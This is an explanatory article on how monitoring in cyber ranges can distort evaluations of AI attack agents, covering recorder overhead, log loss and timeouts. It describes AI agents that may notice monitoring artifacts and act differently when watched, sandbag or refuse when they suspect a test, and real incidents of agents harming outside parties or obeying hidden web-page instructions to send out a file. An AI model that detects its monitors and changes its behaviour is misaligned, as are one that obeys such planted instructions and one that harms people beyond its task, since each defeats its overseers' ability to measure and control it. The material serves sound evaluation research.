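# How heavy monitoring of a cyber range can change the behaviour of the AI agents tested in it

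## What a cyber range records and how recording can alter a test

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines where people can practise or test attacks and defences without touching live systems. Governments, companies and universities use ranges to train staff and students. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with web pages, browsers and email.

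Evaluators now also test AI agents in ranges to learn how far a language model can carry an attack without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a corporate network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

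Evaluators record the run to find out what explains such a score. They add logging to the machines, copy network traffic and keep everything the model wrote. These recording tools are the range's instrumentation, and the records they produce are telemetry. Recording can slow the machines, interfere with the attack, or leave traces that the agent finds. If any of this changes the agent's behaviour or results, the change is called an observer effect, and the score depends partly on the recording equipment.

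### How an agent acts in a range

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads the latest output and issues a command through a tool. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, the agent works from a single attack machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It has full administrator rights on that machine and reaches the target network over a VPN and SSH, two standard kinds of encrypted connection. It starts with the address of an entry point but no map of the network behind it.

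The harness also enforces limits, which matter for recording. *Setting Limits*, a page in the documentation for AISI's evaluation software Inspect, explains that a run that reaches its limit ends early and is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". The page also suggests a shorter timeout for each command, so that one stuck command does not use up the whole run. Published limits vary. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) allowed 300 turns and one hour to the agents that checked its automatically built ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) allowed 500 steps and two hours in each of eight ranges of 15 to 23 hosts.

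Suppose an evaluator has built a typical range of ten hosts, one of which is the agent's attack machine. The harness ends each run after four hours and kills any command that runs for more than 300 seconds.

### From the transcript to the hypervisor

Every harness keeps a transcript of the agent's messages, its commands and the output that came back. This may be enough for a simple task, but it soon falls short in the ten-host range. If an agent writes and runs a script that tries a list of passwords against the other nine machines, the transcript contains only the script, the command that launched it and whatever it printed. If the script printed only its successes, the evaluator cannot tell from the transcript which machines it reached, which logins failed or what it left running in the background. The printed output may also be incomplete, because Inspect by default keeps only the last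 10 megabytes of a command's output and drops the rest without raising an error, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*.

AI agents often run commands whose effects may never reach the transcript, such as python3, which runs Python programs. Liu and colleagues found that, once inside a network, the six AI systems they tested relied mainly on python3 and curl, which fetches data from web addresses.

Two groups have built tools to fill the gap using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines application and system records. When an agent plants a backdoor, an application-level monitor may log a successful "execute script" call while a system-level monitor logs a process writing to a file, and neither record alone reveals the backdoor. In one trial, a coding agent obeyed instructions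 hidden in a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool captured 521 events and merged them into a chain of 37. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a harder case, in which one process writes a file and an unrelated process reads it later. Its monitor reconstructed such a chain that was absent from the application's own trace. The researchers staged this scenario to test their tool, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how often.

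Evaluators can record at several depths:

| Layer | Where the recorder runs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | In the harness | Messages, commands, returned output | Whatever a program does without printing it |
| Shell histories, keystrokes, clipboard | On the attack machine | Commands as typed, with their timing | The inner working of scripts |
| Operating-system events | Inside each instrumented machine | Process starts, file access, system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) | The agent's reasons; machines without a recorder |
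| Network traffic | At switches, routers or exits from the range | Packets, summaries of connections, intrusion alerts | Activity within one machine; the content of encrypted traffic |
| Hypervisor | On the physical host, beneath the virtual machines | Memory, disk and processor state | Ready-made meaning: analysts must rebuild processes and files from raw data |

Recording inside a machine usually requires a capture agent, an installed program that collects telemetry and is separate from the AI agent. Hypervisor and network recording are forms of out-of-guest capture, which runs outside any machine the AI agent can reach.

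A further layer of monitoring can be useful even when the transcript is complete. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then reviewed transcripts from 122 runs, both by machine and by hand, and found ten runs in which agents had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

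### A heavily recorded range: GAMBiT

The fullest description of an instrumented range comes from a study of human attackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between July 2024 and March 2025, on how cognitive biases affect hackers' decisions. Each had 19 or 20 skilled participants, who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network of about 40 virtual machines. Every participant had a private copy of the network and started from an identical Kali Linux machine.

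The researchers logged keystrokes, clipboard contents and time-stamped shell histories on that Kali machine. They also captured full packets on the network and ran Suricata, a program that raises alerts on suspicious traffic. Participants kept notes and filled in hourly reports, and a common clock synchronised all the streams. The archives came to 723 gigabytes for the first experiment (roughly 38 gigabytes per person) and 2.8 terabytes for the third (roughly 140 gigabytes per person).

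Despite its volume, the record has gaps. Beltz and colleagues note that they observed the machines under attack only through the network, and they describe no recorders on those machines, no system-call tracing and no hypervisor capture. The paper in one place describes packet capture on all subnets and in another only at the range's exits. The difference matters because a recorder at an exit misses traffic between two internal machines. An evaluator of AI agents could not simply copy the set-up, because an agent that works through a harness has no keyboard to log, and a shell that runs one command at a time for a program normally writes no history.

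GAMBiT also shows how easily a change in monitoring can be confused with the change being tested. The first experiment included lures designed to trigger biases. The second removed them to serve as a control, but it also added hourly questions about reasoning and mood and captured traffic at more points. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the lures, the extra questions or both. Every group was recorded, so the data cannot be used to measure the size of an observer effect.

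### Three routes to an observer effect

Recording can change a run even if the agent doesn't notice it. Instrumentation uses processor time, memory and disk, and it adds delay; these effects are called its overhead. In their makers' own tests, the two eBPF tools above caused an average slowdown of a few per cent. In the ten-host range, a network scan that takes 290 seconds without instrumentation takes about 302 seconds with a 4% slowdown, and the harness kills it at 300. The agent then gets a timeout error instead of a list of open services. It may retry, shorten the scan or turn to another machine, which changes the rest of the run.

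Some monitoring tools interfere with a test directly because they do more than record. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies install to watch their machines, can also block programs or delete files that it flags as hostile. In some of Liu and colleagues' ranges, anti-virus software removed a webshell, a small program through which an attacker controls a web server, and the agents altered the program and got back in. The researchers had included the anti-virus software as part of the challenge, but an evaluator who installs a similar product only for its logs and leaves blocking switched on creates the same obstacle by accident. Copying packets at a switch avoids this risk.

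The last way recording can alter a test is through what the agent can see. A visible artifact is any process, file, certificate, delay or other sign of instrumentation that the agent could observe. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) compare agents with malware, some of which checks for analysis tools and behaves well when it finds them. They argue that an agent could do the same with its ordinary tools, because a list of running processes can reveal instrumentation and a clock can reveal unusual delays. They add that agents are not malware, and their paper makes an argument about method without reporting an experiment.

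Between a visible sign and a changed result lie several steps, any of which may fail. Take a capture agent running on one of the ten hosts. Its process exists. The AI agent must list the processes on that host, which it might do anyway while looking for a way to gain higher privileges. It must then pick the name out of perhaps two hundred lines and take it to mean something. Lastly it must do something it would not otherwise have done. For a single sign, the chance of a changed run is a product:

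P(change) = P(reads the sign) × P(interprets it, having read it) × P(acts differently, having interpreted it)

If the three probabilities were one half, one fifth and one tenth, which are invented values, the result would be one run in a hundred. A real range has many signs, and a long run gives the agent many chances to encounter them, so the total could be much higher. The formula is mainly useful for showing which probabilities a piece of evidence helps to estimate. An inventory of artifacts does not help to estimate any of the three, and a model's remark that it has noticed a logger does not settle the last one.

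### Signs of monitoring and signs of a test

An agent that finds a recorder has learned that somebody may be watching, but not necessarily that it is in a test, because company networks carry much the same equipment. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for testing AI on defensive work, assumes that a company's security team has Windows event logs, Linux audit records, EDR logs, system-call traces, firewall logs and packet captures. A file server with a production sensor on it would therefore look ordinary to an attacker.

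Signs of a test often have nothing to do with recording. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that AISI told an agent called OpenClaw to find out all it could about its sandbox. The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and reasoned that it was in an evaluation. AISI adds that removing details may not help, because an empty environment is itself suspicious. The harness can also leave signs. Inspect, for example, places its own program files inside the sandbox for some tools.

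An object's class can depend on where it is. An EDR sensor on a target machine is normal, but a keylogger on the attacker's own Kali machine, where GAMBiT had one, is much odder because few intruders log their own keystrokes. A standard logging program is also odd if it writes to a folder named after the evaluation.

Whether an agent takes monitoring as a sign of a defender or of a test can change how it behaves. An attacker that suspects a defender has reason to stay quiet, and doing so under observation is part of the skill a range should measure. A model that suspects a test might instead refuse, underperform on purpose (sandbagging), or grow careless because it believes its actions have no consequences.

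### What the distortion falls on

Most range scores measure capability, for example by counting the steps an AI agent completes or the hosts it takes over. Overhead and interference from monitoring will usually lower these scores. Monitoring can also raise them, because a capture agent that runs with administrator rights on all ten hosts gives the AI agent another program to attack.

Propensity is what an agent chooses to do when it has several options, including whether it stays within the task. The agent's beliefs about its surroundings matter more here. After the July incident, AISI could not say how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario, and called the evidence mixed. Propensity also affects capability scores. In Liu and colleagues' attack trials inside company-like networks, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 times with safety refusals, and the researchers excluded those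 trials from its success rate. If a visible sign of testing makes a model refuse more or less often, it changes which runs are counted.

Detectability, or how readily a defender would notice the attack, is the most awkward of the three to measure, because the instrumentation that measures it may also alter it. Agents in Liu and colleagues' ranges repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract and record intruders, and left warnings in the logs. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for raising alarms when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, so noisy behaviour there is weak evidence of how the model would act where alarms had consequences. If an overloaded recorder drops events, the agent looks stealthier than it was. If the agent notices a sensor and acts more quietly, the low alert count may be accurate only for companies that run that sensor.

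## Measuring what each recording method costs

Linux offers four main ways to record system calls: ptrace, the audit system, kernel modules and eBPF. They differ in how they interrupt programs and how they move data to disk, and these differences largely determine their overhead.

### How each method intercepts an event

The tracing tool strace relies on ptrace, the interface debuggers use to control other programs. *strace Wow Much Syscall* (Gregg, 2014) explains that strace pauses the traced program at the start and end of every system call. At each pause the processor switches from the program to the tracer and back, which makes four switches per call. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), a technical report on a debugger called RR, notes that for common calls, such as checking the time, even one switch takes far longer than the call itself. In measurements from gVisor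 (2021), a sandbox that can intercept calls through ptrace, a trivial call took 62 nanoseconds natively and 6,249 in ptrace mode. gVisor does more than record, so the figure is only a rough guide, but at that rate a file search that makes a million system calls would take about six seconds longer.

The Linux audit system works inside the kernel, so it avoids the switch to a tracer. *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) describes how it handles a system call. The kernel checks the call against an administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel builds a record, puts it in a queue in memory and returns control to the program. Two background programs, kauditd and auditd, move the queued records to disk. The program that made the call waits while the kernel builds the record, but normally not while auditd writes it. If records arrive faster than the background programs can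 process them, the queue overflows and some are lost.

Bansal and colleagues found that auditing on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and slow computer, added at most about 100 microseconds to a system call when a rule matched, and 1 microsecond or less when none did. *Are we there yet?* (2023), a study of security monitoring tools in industry, attributes auditd's high overhead to its heavy processing and to Netlink, the channel that carries records out of the kernel.

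A kernel module is code that an administrator compiles separately and loads into the kernel, where it can read events directly. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, find that capture inside the kernel is generally efficient, but warn that each module fits only one kernel version and that a faulty module can crash the machine. The version limit is awkward in a cyber range, where a target may need an old kernel for the attack to work.

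eBPF programs, which also run inside the kernel, can attach to it in several ways:

- A kprobe replaces an instruction in the kernel with a breakpoint. When the processor reaches the breakpoint, it interrupts its normal work, runs the eBPF program and then carries on. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) describes the same technique for ordinary programs: the kernel saves the original instruction and writes a breakpoint over it.
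- A tracepoint is a place that kernel developers have marked in advance with an instruction that does nothing. Attaching a program turns that instruction into a call to a general dispatcher, which copies the event's details into a record and hands it to every attached program.
- A "tracing" program, in the narrow sense of the eBPF type with that name, also starts from an empty instruction but skips the dispatcher. The kernel generates a short piece of code for that one function, and this code passes the details straight to the program.
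- An LSM program (for Linux Security Modules) uses a similar shortcut at the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation.

According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), such direct calls make tracing practical even on busy production machines. Old kernels also limit the choice here. Houssel and colleagues report that kprobe programs need version 4.1 or later, tracing programs 5.5 or later, and LSM programs 5.7 or later.

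### Getting the data out of the kernel

Once a recorder has caught an event, it still has to pass the data to an ordinary program that writes it to disk. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, estimated the cost on a 12-core machine at about 0.8 microseconds to put a message in the queue and 2.9 microseconds to wake the logging program. A recorder that did both for every system call could handle only a few hundred thousand calls a second, and a busy machine can make millions. Their own eBPF recorder, eAudit, packs 100 calls into each message and wakes the logging program once every eight messages. The delivery cost per call then falls from 3.7 microseconds to:

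0.8 / 100 + 2.9 / (100 × 8) ≈ 0.01 microseconds

The drawback is that events wait in memory. By the formula in the same paper, eAudit can hold up to (12 + 8) × 100 = 2,000 events on a 12-core machine. Sekar and colleagues found far more records waiting in older tools, between about 50,000 and several hundred thousand in CamFlow (a research recorder), sysdig (a widely used monitoring tool) and auditd. An evaluator who destroys the virtual machines as soon as a run ends could lose that many records from the last stage of the attack.

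Larger records also slow the test more. In a test imitating a mail server, eAudit's records averaged 17 bytes, sysdig's 175 and auditd's 850, although all three held the same information about each call. When the researchers padded eAudit's records to roughly the size of sysdig's, the test took up to about 50% longer on one or two cores, and the slowdown was many times larger on eight or twelve cores.

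### What eBPF recording costs in processor time

Houssel and colleagues compared the eBPF program types on a 24-core machine running Debian 12, using three workloads. The network workload opened 50,000 web connections to a local server, the file workload wrote 50,000 files of 512 kilobytes, and the process workload ran the small program echo 50,000 times. They fixed the processor's speed and ran each test ten times after ten warm-up runs. They defined overhead as the relative increase in processor time over the same workload without recording.

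| eBPF program type | Where it attaches | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | System call, entry only | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| Tracepoint | System call, entry only | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Kprobe | System call, entry only | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Tracing | Security check, entry and exit | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| Kprobe | Security check, entry and exit | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
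| LSM | Security check, one attachment | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

At the system calls, direct calls added the least overhead and breakpoints the most, as expected from how they work. But the workload affected overhead much more than the program type did. Recording file creation added several times as much overhead as recording connections or new processes, partly because a recorder at the system call has to inspect all 100,000 file openings to find the 50,000 that create a file.

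A recorder attached only at the entry to a call captures what the program requested but not whether the kernel allowed it. Most types need a second attachment at the exit to record the outcome. The LSM program needs only one because the researchers placed it last in the chain of security checks, where it runs only for operations that the earlier checks have allowed. This suits the researchers, who want to reconstruct what happened on a machine, but it suits an evaluator less well, because a file that the agent tried and failed to open is also part of the attack. Recording failures as well incurs the overhead of attachments at both entry and exit.

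These percentages are probably a lower limit for a cyber range, because each program captured only one kind of event on a large machine, while a range recorder may trace dozens of different system calls on a virtual machine with two cores.

Discarding unwanted events early saves work. To measure this, Houssel and colleagues ran two copies of each workload in separate containers (isolated groups of processes that share one kernel) and recorded only one of them. They could filter in three places. An LSM program can attach to a single container, so that it never runs for the other. It can also run for every event and discard the irrelevant ones, or pass everything on for the logging program to sort out later. The results for LSM programs were:

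| When the filtering happens | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program runs | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| After capture | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

Filtering after capture also doubled the volume of data. Filtering before the program runs requires Linux 6.0 or later and is most useful in a range that runs its hosts as containers on one machine. Where each host is a full virtual machine with its own kernel, filtering out background services instead is risky. An attacker who breaks into a web server then works through the server's own processes, so the filter would discard records of the attack along with those of routine activity.

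### Why overhead must be read together with log loss

Houssel and colleagues also tested complete recording systems. Some of these need a modified kernel, so the researchers ran each one in its own Fedora 35 virtual machine, with its default settings. The results are therefore not directly comparable with the figures above. To find out how much each system missed, they counted an event whose true number they knew, such as the 50,000 process starts:

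log loss = (1 − recorded events / expected events) × 100%

| System | Overhead | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 5.9% network, 12% file | None in any workload |
| CamFlow | 55% network, 45% file | About 95% network, 96% file, none on processes |
| SPADE, which uses auditd | 13.4% process | 91–99% |

SPADE lost more than nine events in ten, so its overhead alone doesn't show whether it is a reasonable choice. A recorder that drops an event avoids most of the work of recording it. On Bansal and colleagues' Raspberry Pi, a system call took up to 100 microseconds longer when the audit system recorded it, but no more than 20 microseconds longer when the queue was full and the record was lost. Sekar and colleagues found a similar pattern with CamFlow. When their file test ran at full speed, CamFlow lost about two-thirds of the events and its overhead was about 50%. When they slowed the test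 until CamFlow lost less than 10%, the overhead rose to about 360%.

eAudit's advantage comes partly from doing less work. While the machine is running, CamFlow and SPADE build a graph of which process touched which file, whereas eAudit only writes a stream of events and leaves the graph to be built later. This has no disadvantage for evaluators who analyse a run only after it has finished.

The studies disagree about auditd. In Sekar and colleagues' tests it lost no events, but it made one workload about five times slower and another eight times slower. The difference may come from the set-up. Sekar and colleagues tuned auditd for its best performance and ran it directly on a physical machine, while Houssel and colleagues ran it in a virtual machine and counted the output of SPADE, which processes auditd's records further. An overloaded recorder can either hold programs back until it catches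 up, which distorts the agent's run, or let them run and drop events, which distorts the evidence. An evaluator needs to know which will happen.

Even eAudit sometimes loses events. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, repeated each test 30 times on virtual machines with 36 logical cores. With 16 threads running, eAudit lost between 0 and 4.9% of events, depending on the workload. QuickLog2, which adds cryptographic protection to auditd, lost between 31% and 98%.

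A low average loss can also hide a serious gap, because queues overflow when activity is most intense. If a burst of password guessing produces 3% of a run's events and the recorder drops two-thirds of them, the loss for the whole run is only 2%. A larger queue helps only up to a point. Bansal and colleagues raised the audit queue from its default of 8,192 entries to 50,000, but a drone's autopilot software still filled it, and larger values made the machine hang or crash.

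### Processor time and elapsed time

A harness counts elapsed time when it enforces a limit such as the 300 seconds per command in the ten-host range. Processor time is a poor guide to how much elapsed time a recorder adds. It leaves out the time a program spends waiting for the disk, for space in a queue or for its turn on a busy processor. It can also overstate the delay, since a recorder that works on an otherwise idle core uses processor time without delaying anything.

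eAudit shows how far the two can diverge. Across seven workloads on one to twelve cores, the recorder's processor time averaged 3.1% of the workload's own, but the workloads took about 18% longer to finish. Without the three tests that Sekar and colleagues had designed to push system calls to the limit, the average slowdown was 5.8%. One of those three was a simple file search with the find command, which an attacker looking for passwords might well run.

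Averages show even less of the slowdown when a machine is close to its limit. In *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, Trivedi and Pranava (2026) sent 200 requests a second to a web application on a machine with two virtual processors, first without an eBPF recorder and then with one. With the recorder, the number of requests completed per second fell by only 4.4%, but the median delay rose from 112 to 542 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile (the delay that the slowest 1% of requests exceed) rose from 688 milliseconds to 7.9 seconds. Any tool with a five-second timeout would have started to report failures.

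This was a single comparison of two three-minute periods, with the recorder off in the first, so some of the change could have another cause. Trivedi and Pranava suspect that the recorder and the web server were competing for the processor, but they did not test a lighter load. *Are we there yet?* somewhat supports this explanation. In its tests, recorders increased the running time of the web server Nginx by as much as 821% on single-core machines, and the overhead shrank as the number of cores grew. These figures are low estimates because the researchers wrote the records to memory instead of to a disk or network.

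These results don't apply to recorders that work differently. *Are we there yet?* left Event Tracing for Windows, the operating system's built-in source of event data, out of its overhead tests. The overhead of packet capture depends on traffic, not on system calls. The data from the third GAMBiT experiment averaged about 2.4 megabytes a second per person. An ordinary disk can easily handle that, so the short bursts during a scan are the part to test. Inspection from the hypervisor may pause the whole virtual machine while it reads the memory, and the machine's own processor statistics may not show the pause.

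### Benchmarking a range

The results depend heavily on the machine and the workload, so evaluators need to take measurements on their own range. The following procedure combines the better features of these studies.

1. Choose workloads that resemble an attack and produce a known number of events. For the ten-host range, these could be a scan of fixed ports on the other nine machines, a script that starts 50,000 short processes and a search through a large directory. Use scripts for this and not an AI agent, which may do something different each time.

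2. Copy the conditions of the real evaluation. Give each machine the same number of processors and the same memory, and run all ten at once on the same physical host, because virtual machines that share a host can slow one another down.

3. Measure a baseline with all the instrumentation switched off. Do some warm-up runs first, then at least ten measured runs with recording and ten without. Alternate between the two, so that a gradual change in the host does not look like an effect of the recorder.

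4. Switch on one recorder at a time, and then all of them together. Two recorders that write to the same disk may be harmless separately and slow in combination.

5. Note the processor time, the elapsed time and the delay of each individual operation. Take the elapsed time from a clock outside the virtual machine. Report the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum as well as the mean. Suppose recording adds 10 milliseconds to 990 commands and 30 seconds to another ten. The mean delay is only 0.3 seconds, but those ten commands may run into a time limit. The 99th percentile also needs plenty of data: three minutes at 200 requests a second gives 36,000 measurements, 360 of them in the slowest 1%, whereas a hundred scans give only one.

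6. Calculate the log loss separately for process starts, file openings and connections, since a recorder may keep up with one and not another. Avoid checking the recorder's queue too often while the test is running. Bansal and colleagues checked theirs every two seconds, because more frequent checks changed the behaviour of the program they were measuring.

7. If events are missing, add pauses to the workload until the loss stops, as Sekar and colleagues did. Sysdig needed their tests to run about three times slower before it captured everything, and CamFlow needed them to run 8 to 16 times slower. The event rate at that point is the most the recorder can handle, and the evaluator can compare it with the busiest few seconds of a real agent's run.

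## Working out whether slowdown or interference changes the result

A recorder that slows a machine changes the score only if the delay costs the agent something it would otherwise have achieved. To find out, an evaluator can begin with the time lost. If commands take up a share f of the run and recording slows them by a share s, the run needs f × s more time. Suppose the agent in the ten-host range spends 30% of its four hours (72 minutes) waiting for commands, and recording makes commands 10% slower:

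0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

The loss is 3% of the run, or 7.2 minutes. The model spends most of the other 70% of the time reasoning and writing, usually on other computers that the recorder does not slow.

### What the lost time is worth

A share of 30% is realistic for agents that write software. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed coding agents on 144 tasks and found that commands took an average of 20% of working time with one model and 35% with another. Single tasks ranged from 0% to 86%, and at 86% the same slowdown would take up more than 20 minutes of a four-hour run. The share also depends on the model. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, two Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands when the time limit was long, and they started fewer commands in the background than two GPT models did. An attacking agent that waits for network scans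 may have a different share, so evaluators should calculate it from the times in their own transcripts.

*OWE-Bench* also gives a rough idea of how much losing time lowers scores, because it tested models under limits from 1/128 of the normal time up to the full amount. Towards the longest limits, each doubling of the time added about 5 points for the GPT models and 10 for the Claude models. Losing 3% of the time is about 0.044 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.97), which would lower scores by about 0.2 to 0.4 points. That is well below the ordinary noise in such scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

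Lost time matters even less if a run ends before its time limit, either because the agent finishes or because it reaches the harness's step limit. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. But in Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues' *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), more than half of the failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, ended because time ran out.

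An evaluator can estimate the effect of a slowdown from existing runs. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents on reasoning problems, re-scored finished attempts under 17 shorter time limits, counting correct answers that arrived too late as failures. To estimate the effect of a 3% slowdown in the ten-host range, the evaluator would take runs made with only the transcript switched on and ignore every step completed after minute 233 (the 240-minute limit divided by 1.03).

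This method assumes that a slower agent does the same things, only later, which may be wrong for models that plan according to how much time they have. When *OWE-Bench* told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for an aircraft design task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Such a model might skip a last scan because it is running late, and then finish before the time limit. An evaluator who gives the agent extra time to make up for the recorder, and tells it so, may also change the score by changing how the agent plans.

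### When a delay becomes a failure

The 300-second limit on each command can make the same 10% slowdown much more damaging, because a 280-second command now takes 308 seconds and fails. Such limits are common. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of agent training, used 300 seconds per command on two coding benchmarks. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep their access to a machine in a range, applies the same limit to the evaluator's own commands, including the checks that determine the score. If recording slows one of these checks past the limit, the agent could be scored as failing a test when it had succeeded.

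A slowdown can cause timeouts in commands that would normally finish just inside the time limit. For a limit L and a slowdown s, these commands normally take between L / (1 + s) and L. With a 300-second limit, that is 273 to 300 seconds at a 10% slowdown and 288 to 300 seconds at 4%. The value of s should be the slowdown of long commands under heavy load, not the average for all commands. The evaluator can count the commands in this range in runs without instrumentation. If there are none, this limit is unlikely to cause new failures.

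Most commands are far too short for a slowdown to put them at risk. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed the use of two coding agents and found that calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of Claude's tool calls but 92% of its tool time. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 3.1% and 61%. A recorder that slows every command by the same proportion therefore adds most of its delay to a few long commands.

One of these failures can lower the score much more in a range than in an ordinary benchmark. Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks are separate, so one extra timeout lowers a run's score by about one point. In a chain of 32 steps, such as AISI's The Last Ones, an agent that cannot get past step 12 also loses the 20 steps after it. The agent may still recover from a timeout by splitting the scan into shorter ones, so the evaluator has to read what happened after the timeout before attributing the final score to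 it.

Two studies of Terminal-Bench show that time limits can strongly affect results. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2. Codex scored about 20 percentage points higher under the normal limits, but most of the gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long, so it mainly reflected speed rather than ability. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the time and memory limits from an earlier version of the benchmark. Scores rose by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out. GPT-5.2 gained 12 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.0 gained less than one. These changes were far larger than the slowdown a recorder would cause, so the studies don't give the effect of a 10% slowdown. They suggest, though, that any effect will be concentrated in a few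 tasks and may alter the gap between two models.

### Memory, disks, password cracking and timing

Memory has a similar threshold. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, memory use averaged 264 megabytes but peaked at 4,060, in bursts that lasted only one or two seconds. A recorder that permanently occupies 300 megabytes is harmless on a machine with memory to spare, but if the machine has just enough for the peak, Linux may kill a process to free memory. That process could be the agent's tool, a service under attack or the recorder itself. A memory reading taken once a minute would probably miss the burst, so the evaluator should check the kernel's record of killed processes.

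Disks fill more predictably. At the data rate of the third GAMBiT experiment, about 2.4 megabytes a second, a four-hour run produces about 35 gigabytes. If the recorder writes this to a 40-gigabyte disk that also holds the attack machine's operating system and tools, the disk may fill before the run ends. The agent's programs then can't save their results. The recording may also stop, leaving no record of what went wrong.

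Password cracking, in which a program tests millions of guesses against a stolen password hash (a scrambled form of the password), depends on processor speed. It makes few system calls, so recording them adds little delay, but a recorder that competes for the same processor core slows it down. With a 10% slowdown, the program tests 91% as many guesses before the time limit. If the password is in the remaining 9% of the list, the step fails; if the password comes earlier, the step still succeeds, but slightly later. Cracking can also fail for reasons unrelated to the recorder. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes an agent that failed 47 times to crack a password when the real way in was a flaw in how the website compared hashes, which more processor time would not have revealed.

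Timing-dependent exploits are the hardest case because a delay can make them easier or harder. Some attacks work only if the attacker changes a file or setting in the brief interval after a program checks it and before the program uses it. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) describes a tool that pauses a program in that interval so that software developers can test their repairs. One known attack on container software succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs without the tool and in all 100 runs with it. A recorder delays programs far less, and its effect depends on which program it slows. Slowing the program under attack lengthens the interval and may make the exploit easier, whereas slowing the attacker makes it harder.

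Other activity on the machine can also disturb the timing. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux kernel exploits, attributes some failures to background network processing. The disruption does not always grow with the load. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), an attack inferred information from the response times of a language-model server. Its accuracy (where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect) was 0.650 in normal conditions, 0.531 under medium load and 0.574 when the server was fully loaded. An evaluator cannot predict such effects from an average slowdown. If a step in the range depends on timing, the only reliable check is to run that exploit from a script many times, with and without the recorder.

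### How resource limits moved coding scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how computing resources affect an agent's score. The company had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match those on the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing system. Its set-up gave each container exactly the memory and processor time that the benchmark specified, and killed any container as soon as it exceeded those limits. The leaderboard's system tolerated short bursts above them.

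Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | — |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 percentage points (p < 0.01) |

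Between the first two settings, errors fell by almost two-thirds but the score hardly moved, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the specification, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use approaches that had been impossible before. On a statistics task, for example, some models started by installing a large set of standard software, which used up all the memory under tight limits. Others wrote the calculation themselves and needed far less. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs that needs less memory, Anthropic found that five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

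Two of these findings should apply to cyber ranges. First, a short burst of memory use can kill a process even when average use is low, whether it is a tight limit or a recorder that has left little spare memory. Second, crashes are a poor measure of lost points, so an evaluator who finds that a recorder caused crashes in 4% of runs should not assume that it lowered the score by 4 points.

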